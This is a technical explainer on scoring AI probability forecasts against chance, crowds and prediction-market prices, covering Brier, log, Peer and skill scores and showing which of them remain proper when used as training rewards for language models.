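# Scoring AI Forecasts Against Crowds and Markets as a Training Reward

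## Forecasts, proper scores and training by outcomes

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to make such forecasts about politics, finance, technology or war. Once the outcome is known, they compute a score, called a reward, for each of the model's attempts, and training reinforces the attempts with higher rewards. The simplest reward measures accuracy alone. A relative reward measures accuracy against a baseline, which may be chance, other forecasters, or the price in a market where people bet on the same event.

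Most of the questions have yes/no answers. For example, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, asked a model they had trained whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model gave a probability of 0.20, and no meeting took place. The probability a forecaster states is its report, p, here 0.20. The outcome, y, is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The belief, π, is the probability the forecaster holds given all its information. The report may differ from the belief, for example if the forecaster gains by exaggerating.

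### Crowds and prices as forecasts

There are two common ways to combine many people's forecasts of the same question into one number. The first is to ask them for probabilities, as forecasting platforms do. Metaculus, for example, publishes a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. If three users say 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%. It stays at 60% if the third user drops to 1%, whereas the mean falls from 53% to 47%. The combined forecast beats most of the individual forecasters, and the usual explanation is that they have separate information and separate biases, and that the biases partly cancel unless everyone leans the same way.

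On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Observers read a price of 55 cents as a 55% chance. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) worked out some conditions under which this reading is justified. In their simplest model, each trader buys or sells in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and wealth is unrelated to belief. Purchases then equal sales exactly when the price equals the traders' mean belief. If wealth and belief are correlated, the price is a weighted mean that gives more weight to the beliefs of richer traders.

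Under other assumptions about traders, the price can differ from their mean belief. The economist Charles Manski described an extreme case in which everyone stakes all they own. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about three contracts on yes but only one and a half on no, so the market balances when two traders buy no for every one who buys yes. The price then means only that two thirds of the traders put the chance below 33%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders have more ordinary attitudes to risk and their beliefs are spread over ten percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the mean, with the largest gaps near 0 and 1.

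Real prices have faults that this theory does not resolve. The best documented is the favourite-longshot bias, in which outsiders win less often than their prices imply. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) mentions the reverse pattern in American baseball and hockey betting, so the bias is not universal. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi with Polymarket, warns that pooling subject areas can hide large differences in how well prices match the frequency of events. A price is therefore usually good evidence about the chance of an event, but it is better evidence in some subjects than in others.

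### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², so lower is better. The 0.20 on the Iran question scored 0.04. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, and one who is certain and wrong gets 1, the worst possible score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln p after a yes and ln(1 − p) after a no. Higher is better, 0 is perfect, and there is no lower limit. The score becomes steep near certainty. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

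Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome is simpler than either formula, but it rewards them for pushing their reports towards 0 or 1. The FAQ shows this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest report, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while a report of 5% earns 0.80.

Under the Brier and log scores, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and considers reporting 70%, 80% or 90%. The expected score of each report is 0.8 times its score if the event happens plus 0.2 times its score if it doesn't.

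| Report | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Log if yes | Log if no | Expected log (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.170 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.526 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.170 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.545 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely expects a 90% report to score higher than an 80% report four times in five. The 90% report still scores lower on average, because the penalty is so large when the event doesn't happen. Metaculus works through the same example with its own rescaled log score and gets averages of 24, 28 and 21 points for reports of 70%, 80% and 90%.

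For the Brier score a line of algebra covers every belief at once. The expected score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π(1 − π) + (p − π)².

The first term on the right does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second is zero when p equals π and positive otherwise, and it equals 0.01 whether p is ten percentage points above or below π.

The general property is properness. Write S(p, y) for a score with its sign arranged so that higher is better. S is proper if, for every belief π and every report p,

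E[S(π, y)] ≥ E[S(p, y)], where y is 1 with probability π,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = π. Statisticians use both signs, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out. When the Brier score serves as a reward, it appears with a minus sign or as 1 − (p − y)². They credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of the condition in 1956.

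*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that counting a forecast as right when it falls on the correct side of 50% gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance expects the same score from reporting 51%, 80% or 99%, and so has no incentive to report 80%.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected score only by reporting the probability it believes, but that belief can still be badly informed. The score also depends on the recorded outcome, so if the records are wrong 2% of the time, the best report for an event that is certain to happen is 98%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats such errors as a practical problem, citing an automated system that resolved 1–5% of its questions wrongly.

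### Training on resolved questions

Waiting for events is slow, so developers mostly train models on questions that have already been resolved but whose answers are not in the model's earlier training data. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes time as a source of free supervision, because events supply the right answers without human labelling.

For their training run, Afifi and colleagues collected 2,113 Polymarket questions that resolved after the release of their base model, and gave each a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before its resolution. The model receives a question with its resolution criteria and researches it for up to ten turns. It can make at most three web searches, read some pages, and consult economic data that stop at the cutoff. It then submits a probability. One such attempt, from the first search to the final probability, is called a rollout.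 The model makes eight rollouts per question, which differ in their research and conclusions because the model picks its words partly at random. Each rollout receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)².

Next comes the reinforcement. The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each rollout. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of above-average rollouts becomes more likely and that of below-average ones less likely. (The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards, a step that several forecasting teams leave out.)

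Suppose four rollouts report 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. Their rewards are 0.84, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99, which average 0.925. The 90% rollout gets the strongest push because its reward is 0.065 above the average, while the 80% rollout is only 0.035 above, so training on this one question favours overconfidence. If the event had not happened, the 90% rollout would have scored 0.235 below the average and the 80% rollout only 0.065 below. Over many questions with equally strong evidence, where four events in five happen, the average push is +0.015 for 80%, +0.005 for both 70% and 90%, and −0.025 for 60%. A proper score steers the model towards the right probability only through averages like these, so a handful of questions would teach it little.

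Some teams do the research before training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, gathered evidence once for each of about 10,000 questions and put it in the prompt. Mantic then trained only the step from evidence to probability. It found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1.

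What the reward can improve depends on whether the model is given stored evidence or searches for its own during training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a forecaster's shortfall into two gaps. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast possible from everything published by the forecast date and the best forecast possible from what the model found. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the number the model states. With stored evidence, training can close only the reporting gap. With search during the rollout, training can work on both, but a single outcome weeks later is weak evidence about which searches helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this difficulty in assigning credit among the main drawbacks of outcome rewards.

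Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model, either through a retrieved page or through its original training text. To prevent this, developers filter pages by date and choose questions that resolved after the model's release, but Paleka and colleagues found that search engines returned later facts despite a date restriction.

### Why compare with a crowd

A forecaster's average Brier score depends on both their skill and the difficulty of the questions. By the algebra above, someone who knows every probability exactly still has an expected score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance.

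Suppose Anna answers only easy questions about events that happen 5% of the time, and says 10% to each. Her average score is 0.05. Ben answers only questions that look like coin tosses, but he does enough research to sort them into a half with a 70% chance and a half with a 30% chance. He reports those numbers and scores 0.21, so Anna's raw score looks about four times as good. Comparing them with a crowd shows that Ben added a good deal to the common view, while Anna added nothing. On Anna's questions, the crowd says 5% and scores 0.0475, slightly better than she does. On Ben's, it says 50% and scores 0.25, which is 0.04 worse than his score.

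Real question sets differ in the same way. Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 on the 1,265 test questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They scored 0.189 on the 265 test questions of Afifi and colleagues, who had discarded every question with a price below 10% or above 90%, and 0.232 on the 104 of those questions with a price between 30% and 70%. A model that scored 0.19 would be well behind the market on Turtel's questions and level with it on Afifi's full set.

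Forecasters who can choose their questions can exploit this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that anyone who wants to keep an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, that means skipping every question between 10% and 90%. Researchers who study human forecasters therefore adjust scores for the question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the mean score of everyone who answered the question and divides by the spread, while *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts.

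Subtracting the crowd's score does not fix every problem with averaging. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but gives 50% on every coin toss averages about 0.125. Another who gives 5% on every rare event but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and wins. Subtracting the same crowd's score from both does not change their order, because they answered the same questions.

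That limit also matters for training. A model in training does not choose its questions, and all its rollouts on one question face the same difficulty, so the reasons for measuring forecasts relative to a crowd or market do not by themselves justify rewarding a model that way. Rewarding a model for beating the market changes what it is trained to do. This raises the questions of whether the model still does best by reporting its honest probability, and whether it learns to find evidence the crowd has missed or, where it can see the crowd's forecast, to repeat it.

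## The main ways of scoring against a reference forecast

Most comparative scores are difference scores, which subtract the reference forecast's score from the forecaster's score on the same question. A skill score is instead the fraction of the reference forecast's error that the forecaster removes. The reference forecast, q, can be chance, other people's reports or a market price.

Suppose Clara reports 70% on a yes/no question. The market price is 60 cents, and three other forecasters report 40%, 75% and 80%, so their median is 75%. In the formulas below, pₒ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and qₒ is the probability the reference forecast gave to it. For Clara, pₒ is 0.7 if the answer is yes and 0.3 if it is no.

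| Score | Formula | Reference forecast | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 × (1 + log₂ pₒ) | chance, 50% | +48.5 | −73.7 |
| Peer | 100 × (ln pₒ − average of ln qₒ) | each of the other three | +11.9 | −3.5 |
| Relative | log₂ pₒ − log₂ qₒ | median of the others, 75% | −0.10 | +0.26 |
| Brier difference | (q − y)² − (p − y)² | market, 60% | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| Brier skill score, one question | 1 − (p − y)² / (q − y)² | market, 60% | +0.44 | −0.36 |
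| Log difference | ln pₒ − ln qₒ | market, 60% | +0.15 | −0.29 |

If the event happens, Clara beats chance, the market and the average score of the other forecasters, but not their median forecast, because 75% is closer to the truth than her 70%. If it doesn't happen, she beats only the median.

### Chance as the reference

Metaculus derives the Baseline score from the log score. On a yes/no question, it subtracts the score of a 50% forecast and rescales the result so that a perfect forecast earns 100. Doubling the probability given to the actual outcome then adds 100 points. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so scores on these questions range from −897 to +99.9. The median Baseline score on the site was +17 in November 2023. On a question with several options, the reference forecast gives each an equal probability, and a forecaster who gave 50% to the correct one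 of eight options earns +67.

A 50% reference is easy to beat on questions where everyone knows roughly what will happen. In the earlier example, Anna said 10% for events that happen 5% of the time, while Ben sorted questions that looked like coin tosses into events with a 70% chance and events with a 30% chance. Anna's Baseline score averages +69 and Ben's +12. The crowd averages +71 on Anna's questions and 0 on Ben's, so Anna scores far higher than Ben even though she did worse than her crowd and he did much better than his. Sylvain gives an extreme case in *New Tournament Scoring*, a post about Metaculus's tournament rules. If the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow, everyone says 99.9% and earns a Baseline score of about +100, even though no one forecast better than anyone else.

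The Baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% reference, so a high score alone is not evidence that the forecaster beat the crowd. Subtracting the crowd's Baseline score on the same questions cancels the 50% and leaves the difference between the forecaster's and the crowd's log scores, on a different scale.

### Other forecasters as the reference

The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log score of every other forecaster on the question, times 100. If the event in the example happens, Clara scores +11.9, and the forecasters who said 40%, 75% and 80% score −62.7, +21.1 and +29.7. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, because in each comparison one forecaster gains what the other loses. Scores can range from −691 to +691, and a forecaster gets +691 by giving 99.9% to what happened when everyone else gave it 0.1%.

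Because the Peer score averages logarithms, one very bad forecast can raise everyone else's score. If the forecaster at 40% had said 1% and the event happened, Clara's Peer score would rise from +11.9 to +135, even though her own forecast hadn't changed. Her score under the older Relative score would stay at −0.10, because the median of the other three forecasts would still be 75%.

Metaculus defines the Relative score with logarithms to base 2, as in the table, but its tournaments had switched to natural logarithms by 2022 (Metaculus, 2022). The switch multiplies every score by 0.69 and doesn't change the ranking. The 2022 post describes a bot that copies the median whenever it is visible and otherwise makes no forecast. The bot's Relative score is exactly 0 every day on every question.

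The same median would do well on the Peer score. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of its tournament for AI forecasters in early 2026, the median of the human community on the main site averages a Peer score of +14.8. It can average above zero because Peer scores average zero only across participants, and the median is not a participant. It scores well partly because, as noted earlier, it beats most of the individual forecasters. Metaculus adds that it is updated more often.

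There is also a mathematical reason. The average of several numbers' logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average, unless all the numbers are equal. Suppose a newcomer knows nothing about the event and reports the mean of the three other forecasts, 65%. Against those three, the newcomer scores +4.5 if the event happens and +11.9 if it doesn't. Whenever the others disagree, reporting their mean gives a positive score whatever the outcome. Reporting their median can give a negative one. Here the median is 75%, which would score +18.8 if the event happens and −21.7 if it doesn't. But Metaculus points out that the median usually gives the actual outcome a higher probability than the geometric mean of the forecasts, which is the number the Peer score in effect compares with.

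A Peer score also depends on who the peers are. In the 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked ten professional forecasters together with the bots on 99 questions, and the professionals' average scores ranged from +18.6 to +25.3. If Metaculus had compared them only with one another, their scores would have added up to zero on every question. The ten leading bots averaged +13 to +19 against the field of 173 bots, but those scores don't measure how they would do against strong humans. To compare the two groups, Metaculus used a head-to-head score, 100 × ln(pₒ/qₒ), which is a Peer score with a single opponent. The median forecast of a team of ten top bots scored −1.25 against that of the professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to +2.37, so the two teams were roughly level.

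### A market price as the reference

A market price does not depend on which forecasters enter a contest, but it changes over time, so a comparison has to specify when to read it. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions. The contest uses the price at the submission deadline, taken as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. Its "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, averaged over a round of questions. On a single question, an agent that reports 80% when the price is 60 cents scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. An agent that repeats the price always scores 0.

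The algebra for the Brier score gives the expected difference. If π is the true chance of the event, it is

(q − π)² − (p − π)².

If Clara is right that the chance is 70%, she expects to gain 0.01, the square of the ten-point gap between her report and the price. On any single question she gains 0.07 or loses 0.13, so luck affects her total score more than her advantage over the price does until she has answered many questions.

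ForecastBench, a continually updated test of AI forecasters, used a version of this difference on its leaderboard until March 2026. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the score was the forecaster's squared error minus the market's, plus a constant equal to the average difficulty of the questions. The result looked like an ordinary Brier score, with lower numbers better, but it penalised a forecaster less for an error that the market shared. Some ForecastBench questions, such as whether a stock will rise, come from data series and have no market, so the organisers estimated their difficulty from the results of all the forecasting systems.

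The log difference from the market price, ln pₒ − ln qₒ, is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. An average of −0.10 means that the forecaster typically gave the actual outcome about 90% of the probability the market gave it. The log difference puts much more weight on unlikely events than the Brier difference does. If a forecaster says 1% when the price is 5 cents, and the event happens, the Brier difference is −0.08, a smaller loss than Clara's −0.13 after a no. The log difference is −1.61, more than five times Clara's log difference. The choice between the two measures depends on how much it matters to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. Metaculus chose log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare but consequential events.

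In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score and the log difference, which they called "Information-α". They tested 12 language models on 230 past Polymarket events. The models could search an archive of news up to each forecast date but could not see the prices. Most events had several options, and the Brier score here adds up the squared errors of all of them, so it runs higher than on yes/no questions. An equal probability for every option scored 0.771. All 12 models did better than that when they could search, so each would have looked successful if compared only with chance. But the best model scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498, and the average log difference was negative for every model. The market was hard to beat because traders may have known things that were not in the archive.

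### The skill score and its variants

A Brier difference of 0.01 is difficult to interpret without knowing how large the errors were to begin with. It amounts to 5% of the market's error on the test questions of Afifi and colleagues, where prices scored 0.189, and to 21% of the crowd's error on Anna's questions. The skill score expresses the improvement as such a percentage. In Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, it is

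1 − (average error of the forecaster) / (average error of the reference forecast),

with both averages taken over the whole set of questions. They suggest that a gain of 10% over a simple benchmark might justify adopting a new method, while a gain of 1% might not be worth the trouble. By this measure the best model in *Forecast-Dojo* removed 29% of the error of the equal-probability forecast and made 10% more error than the market.

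Computing the ratio on each question and then averaging gives a quite different result. Suppose Clara's event happens, and on a second question she forecasts 10%, the market is at 5%, and the event doesn't happen. Her errors are 0.09 and 0.01, and the market's are 0.16 and 0.0025. Over the two questions together, her skill score is 1 − 0.10/0.1625, or +0.38. But the separate skill scores are +0.44 and −3, which average −1.28. Her small error on the second question lowers the average so much because the market's error was tiny. If the market had been at 0%, its error would have been zero and the ratio would be undefined. A training reward has to assign a number to each attempt, so the skill score is harder to turn into a reward than a difference is.

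Pohle and his co-authors also rule out skill scores based on the log score. A skill score is a ratio that requires average errors above zero, but the log score can be positive or negative for forecasts of quantities such as prices or temperatures. A difference of log scores works with either sign.

Skill scores often use a reference other than a crowd. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from Kalshi, compares them with a forecaster who always reports the base rate, the fraction of the test questions that resolved yes. If ȳ is the base rate, this forecaster's average error is ȳ(1 − ȳ). The base rate is usually harder to beat than 50%. Anna's error is 80% lower than that of someone who always says 50%, but 5% higher than that of someone who always says 5%. Using the base rate also involves some hindsight, because nobody knows its exact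 value before the questions resolve.

*FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents forecast a replay of past events, defines its "Brier skill score" as 1 minus the sum of the squared errors on one question. The reference is in effect a blank answer, which scores 0. One forecast in its worked example gave the Seattle Seahawks 55% to win the 2026 Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. The Seahawks won, so the forecast scored 1 − 0.2025 − 0.0625 − 0.01 = +0.725. An agent that put 15% on the Seahawks and 55% on the Chiefs would have scored below zero, which is worse than leaving the question blank. The score doesn't measure how an agent compares with bookmakers or other forecasters.

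### What a score near zero means

An average Baseline score of zero is poor on most sets of questions, because it is no better than saying 50% every time. A Peer score of zero is average among participants. On the main Metaculus site, the community median has a Peer score of about +15, so a forecaster at +10 is well above average but still behind the community median. A Relative score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the median, which most individual forecasters don't manage, and a zero difference from the market means the forecaster did as well as the market price.

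The last two results are ambiguous, since either skill or copying can produce them. Scores on individual questions help distinguish the two. A forecaster who copies the market price scores zero on every question, while one who forms an independent view and is about as accurate as the market gains on some questions and loses on others, averaging near zero. The independent forecaster may well know things that the market does not, since the average of two equally good forecasts with different errors is usually better than either.

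On Metaculus, forecasters also score zero when they make no forecast. Someone who expects to do worse than the reference can therefore protect their average by skipping the question.

### Forecasts that change over time

Forecasters revise their forecasts as news comes in, and market prices change by the minute. Metaculus therefore averages its scores over the life of a question. In one of its examples, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero, which removes an incentive to start with an exaggerated forecast.

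Time-averaging rewards people for keeping their forecasts up to date as well as for good judgement. A spot score uses only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. On the main Metaculus site, this is usually when the site first reveals the community median, and in the 2026 tournament for bots it was when each question closed. Training rewards for language models are normally spot scores, because a rollout ends in a single forecast. The reference has to come from the same moment as the model's evidence, because a price from a week later would reflect a week of news that the model never had.

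### Why Metaculus split its points in two

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked its users by points that combined a log score relative to 50% with a score that treated the forecast as a bet against every other forecaster on the question. The weights on both parts grew with the number of forecasters. With 30 forecasters, the log score had a weight of 60 and the bets had a weight of 30. With 210, both had a weight of 90. The same forecast could thus earn different points on two questions just because more people had answered one of them, and nobody could tell from a total whether a user had beaten the others or had answered a lot of easy questions.

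Metaculus said it made the change mainly because the points were hard to understand, use and interpret, whereas people can look at two separate scores and decide how to weigh them. The Baseline score replaced the points as a number that users can reliably raise with time and effort, and the Peer score replaced them as a way to compare people who have answered different questions.

The Peer score also replaced the Relative score. The community median is so hard to beat that most forecasters had negative Relative scores, which many found demoralizing and which discouraged them from entering tournaments. Comparing forecasters with the other participants instead of the median moved the average score to zero, with no change in forecasting skill. Metaculus, which credits the idea to Nuño Sempere, also saw a practical advantage, because any improvement in how it combined forecasts would have lowered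 everyone's Relative scores but not their Peer scores.

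## When comparison keeps honest reports optimal

Clara's 70% forecast got six different scores in the last section, but for training, the choice of score matters only if it changes which report scores highest. Subtracting a reference forecast's score doesn't change the best report, but dividing by the reference forecast's error on each question can change it a lot. With division, a forecaster who fully agrees with a market price of 80 cents would do best to report 98.5%.

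### Adding a term and changing the scale

Let S be a proper score, with higher values better, and suppose the forecaster's reward is

R(p, y) = a · S(p, y) + b(y, q).

Here a is a positive number that the forecaster knows before the outcome, and b is any quantity computed from the outcome and the reference forecast. Neither depends on the report p. Then R is proper, and strictly proper if S is.

To prove this, take a forecaster with belief π and compare the honest report with some other report p. On average the honest report is ahead by

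E[R(π, y)] − E[R(p, y)] = a · (E[S(π, y)] − E[S(p, y)]).

The b terms are the same for both reports, so they cancel. The expression in brackets is at least zero because S is proper, and multiplying it by a positive number cannot make it negative. If S is strictly proper, the expression is above zero whenever p differs from π.

Statisticians treat the result as elementary. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) introduce the added term with "clearly" and give no proof. In *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, Taggart and Loveday (2026) call two scores equivalent if one is a constant multiple of the other plus a function of the outcome, and note that equivalent scores have the same best forecasts.

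Several of the scores in the last section have this form:

| Score | S | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (yes/no) | ln pₒ | 100/ln 2, about 144 | 100 |
| Peer | ln pₒ | 100 | −100 × average of ln qₒ |
| Brier difference | −(p − y)² | 1 | (q − y)² |

Suppose Clara believes 70%, with the same market price and the same three peers as before. Her expected scores are:

| Report | Baseline | Peer | Brier difference |
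|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +8.8 | +5.1 | 0 |
| 70% | +11.9 | +7.3 | +0.01 |
| 80% | +7.8 | +4.5 | 0 |

With different peers, every number in the Peer column would shift by the same amount, so 70% would still be the best report. The proof requires that the peers' forecasts stay the same when Clara changes hers, which fails if they can see her report and react to it.

The multiplier a can vary from question to question. On a Metaculus question with N options, the Baseline score has a = 100/ln N, which is 144 for two options and 48 for eight. Forecasters know the number of options in advance, so honest reports stay optimal. They also stay optimal under *FutureSim*'s "Brier skill score" because, despite its name, it is just 1 minus the squared errors.

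With log scores, b is infinite if the market gave 0% to something that then happened, because ln qₒ has no finite value. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye et al.) handles this by raising any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 before taking logarithms, for both the market and the model. For the market, this only changes b. For the model, it creates a small incentive to misreport. On a yes/no question, a report of 0% scores the same as a report of 0.1% if the event happens, and slightly better if it doesn't. A forecaster who puts the chance below about 0.27% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0%. Metaculus avoids the problem by limiting the probabilities forecasters can report.

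A difference score therefore has the same best report as the plain score it contains. Subtracting the market's error doesn't change a forecaster's incentive to be honest or to exaggerate. This holds whatever the forecaster's belief is based on. If seeing the price moves Clara's belief from 75% to 70%, she should report 70%. A forecaster who has nothing to add to the price should report the price, and that report is honest.

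### Dividing by the market's error

The skill score on a single question is 1 − (p − y)²/(q − y)². The divisor does not contain the report, but unlike the b term above, it can change which report is best, because it scales the forecaster's error by an amount that depends on the outcome in a way the forecaster can anticipate. With a price of 80 cents, the market's squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's own squared error is multiplied by 25 after a yes and by about 1.6 after a no. Because errors count 16 times as much after a yes, the forecaster does better on average by keeping the error in that case very small and accepting a larger one after a no.

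The best report minimises the expected ratio,

π(1 − p)²/(1 − q)² + (1 − π)p²/q².

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

π(1 − p)/(1 − q)² = (1 − π)p/q²,

and rearranging,

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) × (q/(1 − q))².

The odds of the best report are the odds of the belief times the square of the market's odds. If the belief and the market are both at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, the best report has odds of 4 × 4² = 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

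| Belief | Market price | Best report | Expected score, honest report | Expected score, best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 98.5% | 0 | +0.69 |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | −2.32 | +0.26 |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | −2.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 60% | 84% | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | +0.36 | +0.36 |

The forecaster in the first row knows nothing that the market doesn't. Exaggerating the price makes its forecasts worse than the market's, even though it seems to remove 69% of the market's error. If the chance really is 80%, reports of 98.5% have an average Brier score of 0.194, while the market's is 0.160.

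In the second row, the forecaster thinks the market price is much too high, yet the best report is even higher than that price. In the third, the forecaster thinks the odds are exactly the reverse of the market's, and the best report is the market price. Honesty is optimal only in the last row, because a market at 50% has the same error whatever happens. At any other price, a model trained on this reward would learn to shift its reports toward the outcome the market favors, without learning anything new about the events.

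Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the general rule. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight w(y) that varies with the outcome, the result is improper, and the best report is the belief multiplied by the weight and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes/no question this is

p = πw(1) / (πw(1) + (1 − π)w(0)).

The per-question skill score is the case w(y) = 1/(q − y)².

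The same rule explains why Metaculus counts the remaining days as zero when a question resolves early. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end. Suppose a simpler question is open for two years, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the event happens at the end of the first year and no chance after that. If the site averaged scores only over the time the question was open, the first-year report would make up the whole score after a yes but only half of it after a no. Because yes would get twice the weight, the best first-year report would be 33%. Counting the missing year as zero gives the first-year report a weight of one half either way, so the best report is 20%.

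An extreme version is to score forecasts only when something dramatic has happened, which gives all other outcomes a weight of zero. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who used the available information perfectly with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. When they kept only the outcomes above 1.64, roughly the top 5%, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Newspapers make this selection when they look for the economist who predicted a crash, and a developer would make it too by training a model only on questions with surprising outcomes.

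Selecting questions by their price does not reward exaggeration, because the price comes before the outcome. When Afifi and colleagues dropped the questions with extreme prices, they changed which events their test covered, but not the incentive to report honestly on the questions they kept.

### Skill scores over many questions

A skill score over a whole test set divides by the market's total error. That divisor still depends on the outcomes, but any one question has only a small effect on it. If D is the market's total error on all the other questions, the best odds on the remaining one are approximately

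π/(1 − π) × (D + q²)/(D + (1 − q)²).

With no other questions, D is zero and the last factor is the square of the market's odds, as before. As D grows, the factor approaches 1 and the best report approaches the belief.

Suppose the forecaster's belief and the market price are both 80% on every question in the set, and the outcomes are independent. The report that maximizes the expected skill score is 98.5% with one question, 87% with ten and 80.6% with a hundred. With a hundred questions, reporting 80.6% instead of 80% raises the expected skill score by only about 0.0002.

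The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in *Hedging and skill scores for probability forecasts* (1973) that both versions are improper. The skill score for individual forecasts can reward considerable hedging, which means reporting something other than one's belief. The skill score for a collection generally rewards only a little hedging, and Murphy judged it approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more. Gneiting and Raftery cite this result when they warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. They also reject Simon Mason's claim, in a 2004 paper, that the Brier skill score is proper.

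Pohle and colleagues seem to disagree with Murphy because they define the skill score differently. They write that skill scores rank forecasters in the same way as expected scores and therefore give them the right incentives, but their skill score is 1 minus the ratio of two expected errors. The market's expected error does not depend on the outcome, so dividing by it only changes a, and the proof above applies. Murphy analysed the ratio of the actual errors, computed after the outcomes are known. The expected value of that ratio is not the ratio of the expected values, and on a single question the difference can be large. When belief and price are both 80%, a report of 98.5% gets 1 − 0.194/0.160 = −0.21 by Pohle and colleagues' definition, while the score computed from the actual errors averages +0.69.

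The two positions agree in large samples. Pohle and his co-authors use the law of large numbers to show that the skill score computed from a sample converges to the one defined by expected errors, so the reward for hedging disappears as the sample grows. This requires many reasonably independent questions. If a hundred questions all depended on the same election and resolved the same way, the market's average error would be either 0.04 or 0.64, just as on a single question, and the best report would again be 98.5%.

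When the skill score is used to rank models on one finished test, the hedging problem matters only if someone built or trained a model to exploit it. The score divides every model's error by the same number, so it ranks them in the same order as their Brier scores do. *TimeSeek* (2026) uses the pooled ratio this way, with the market price at the time of each forecast as the reference. Four models beat the price soon after the markets opened, and the best of them, a Claude model, had a skill score of +0.167. Shortly before the markets closed, every model was below −0.7. Part of the fall may come from a smaller divisor, because the market's own error usually shrinks as the outcome becomes clear.

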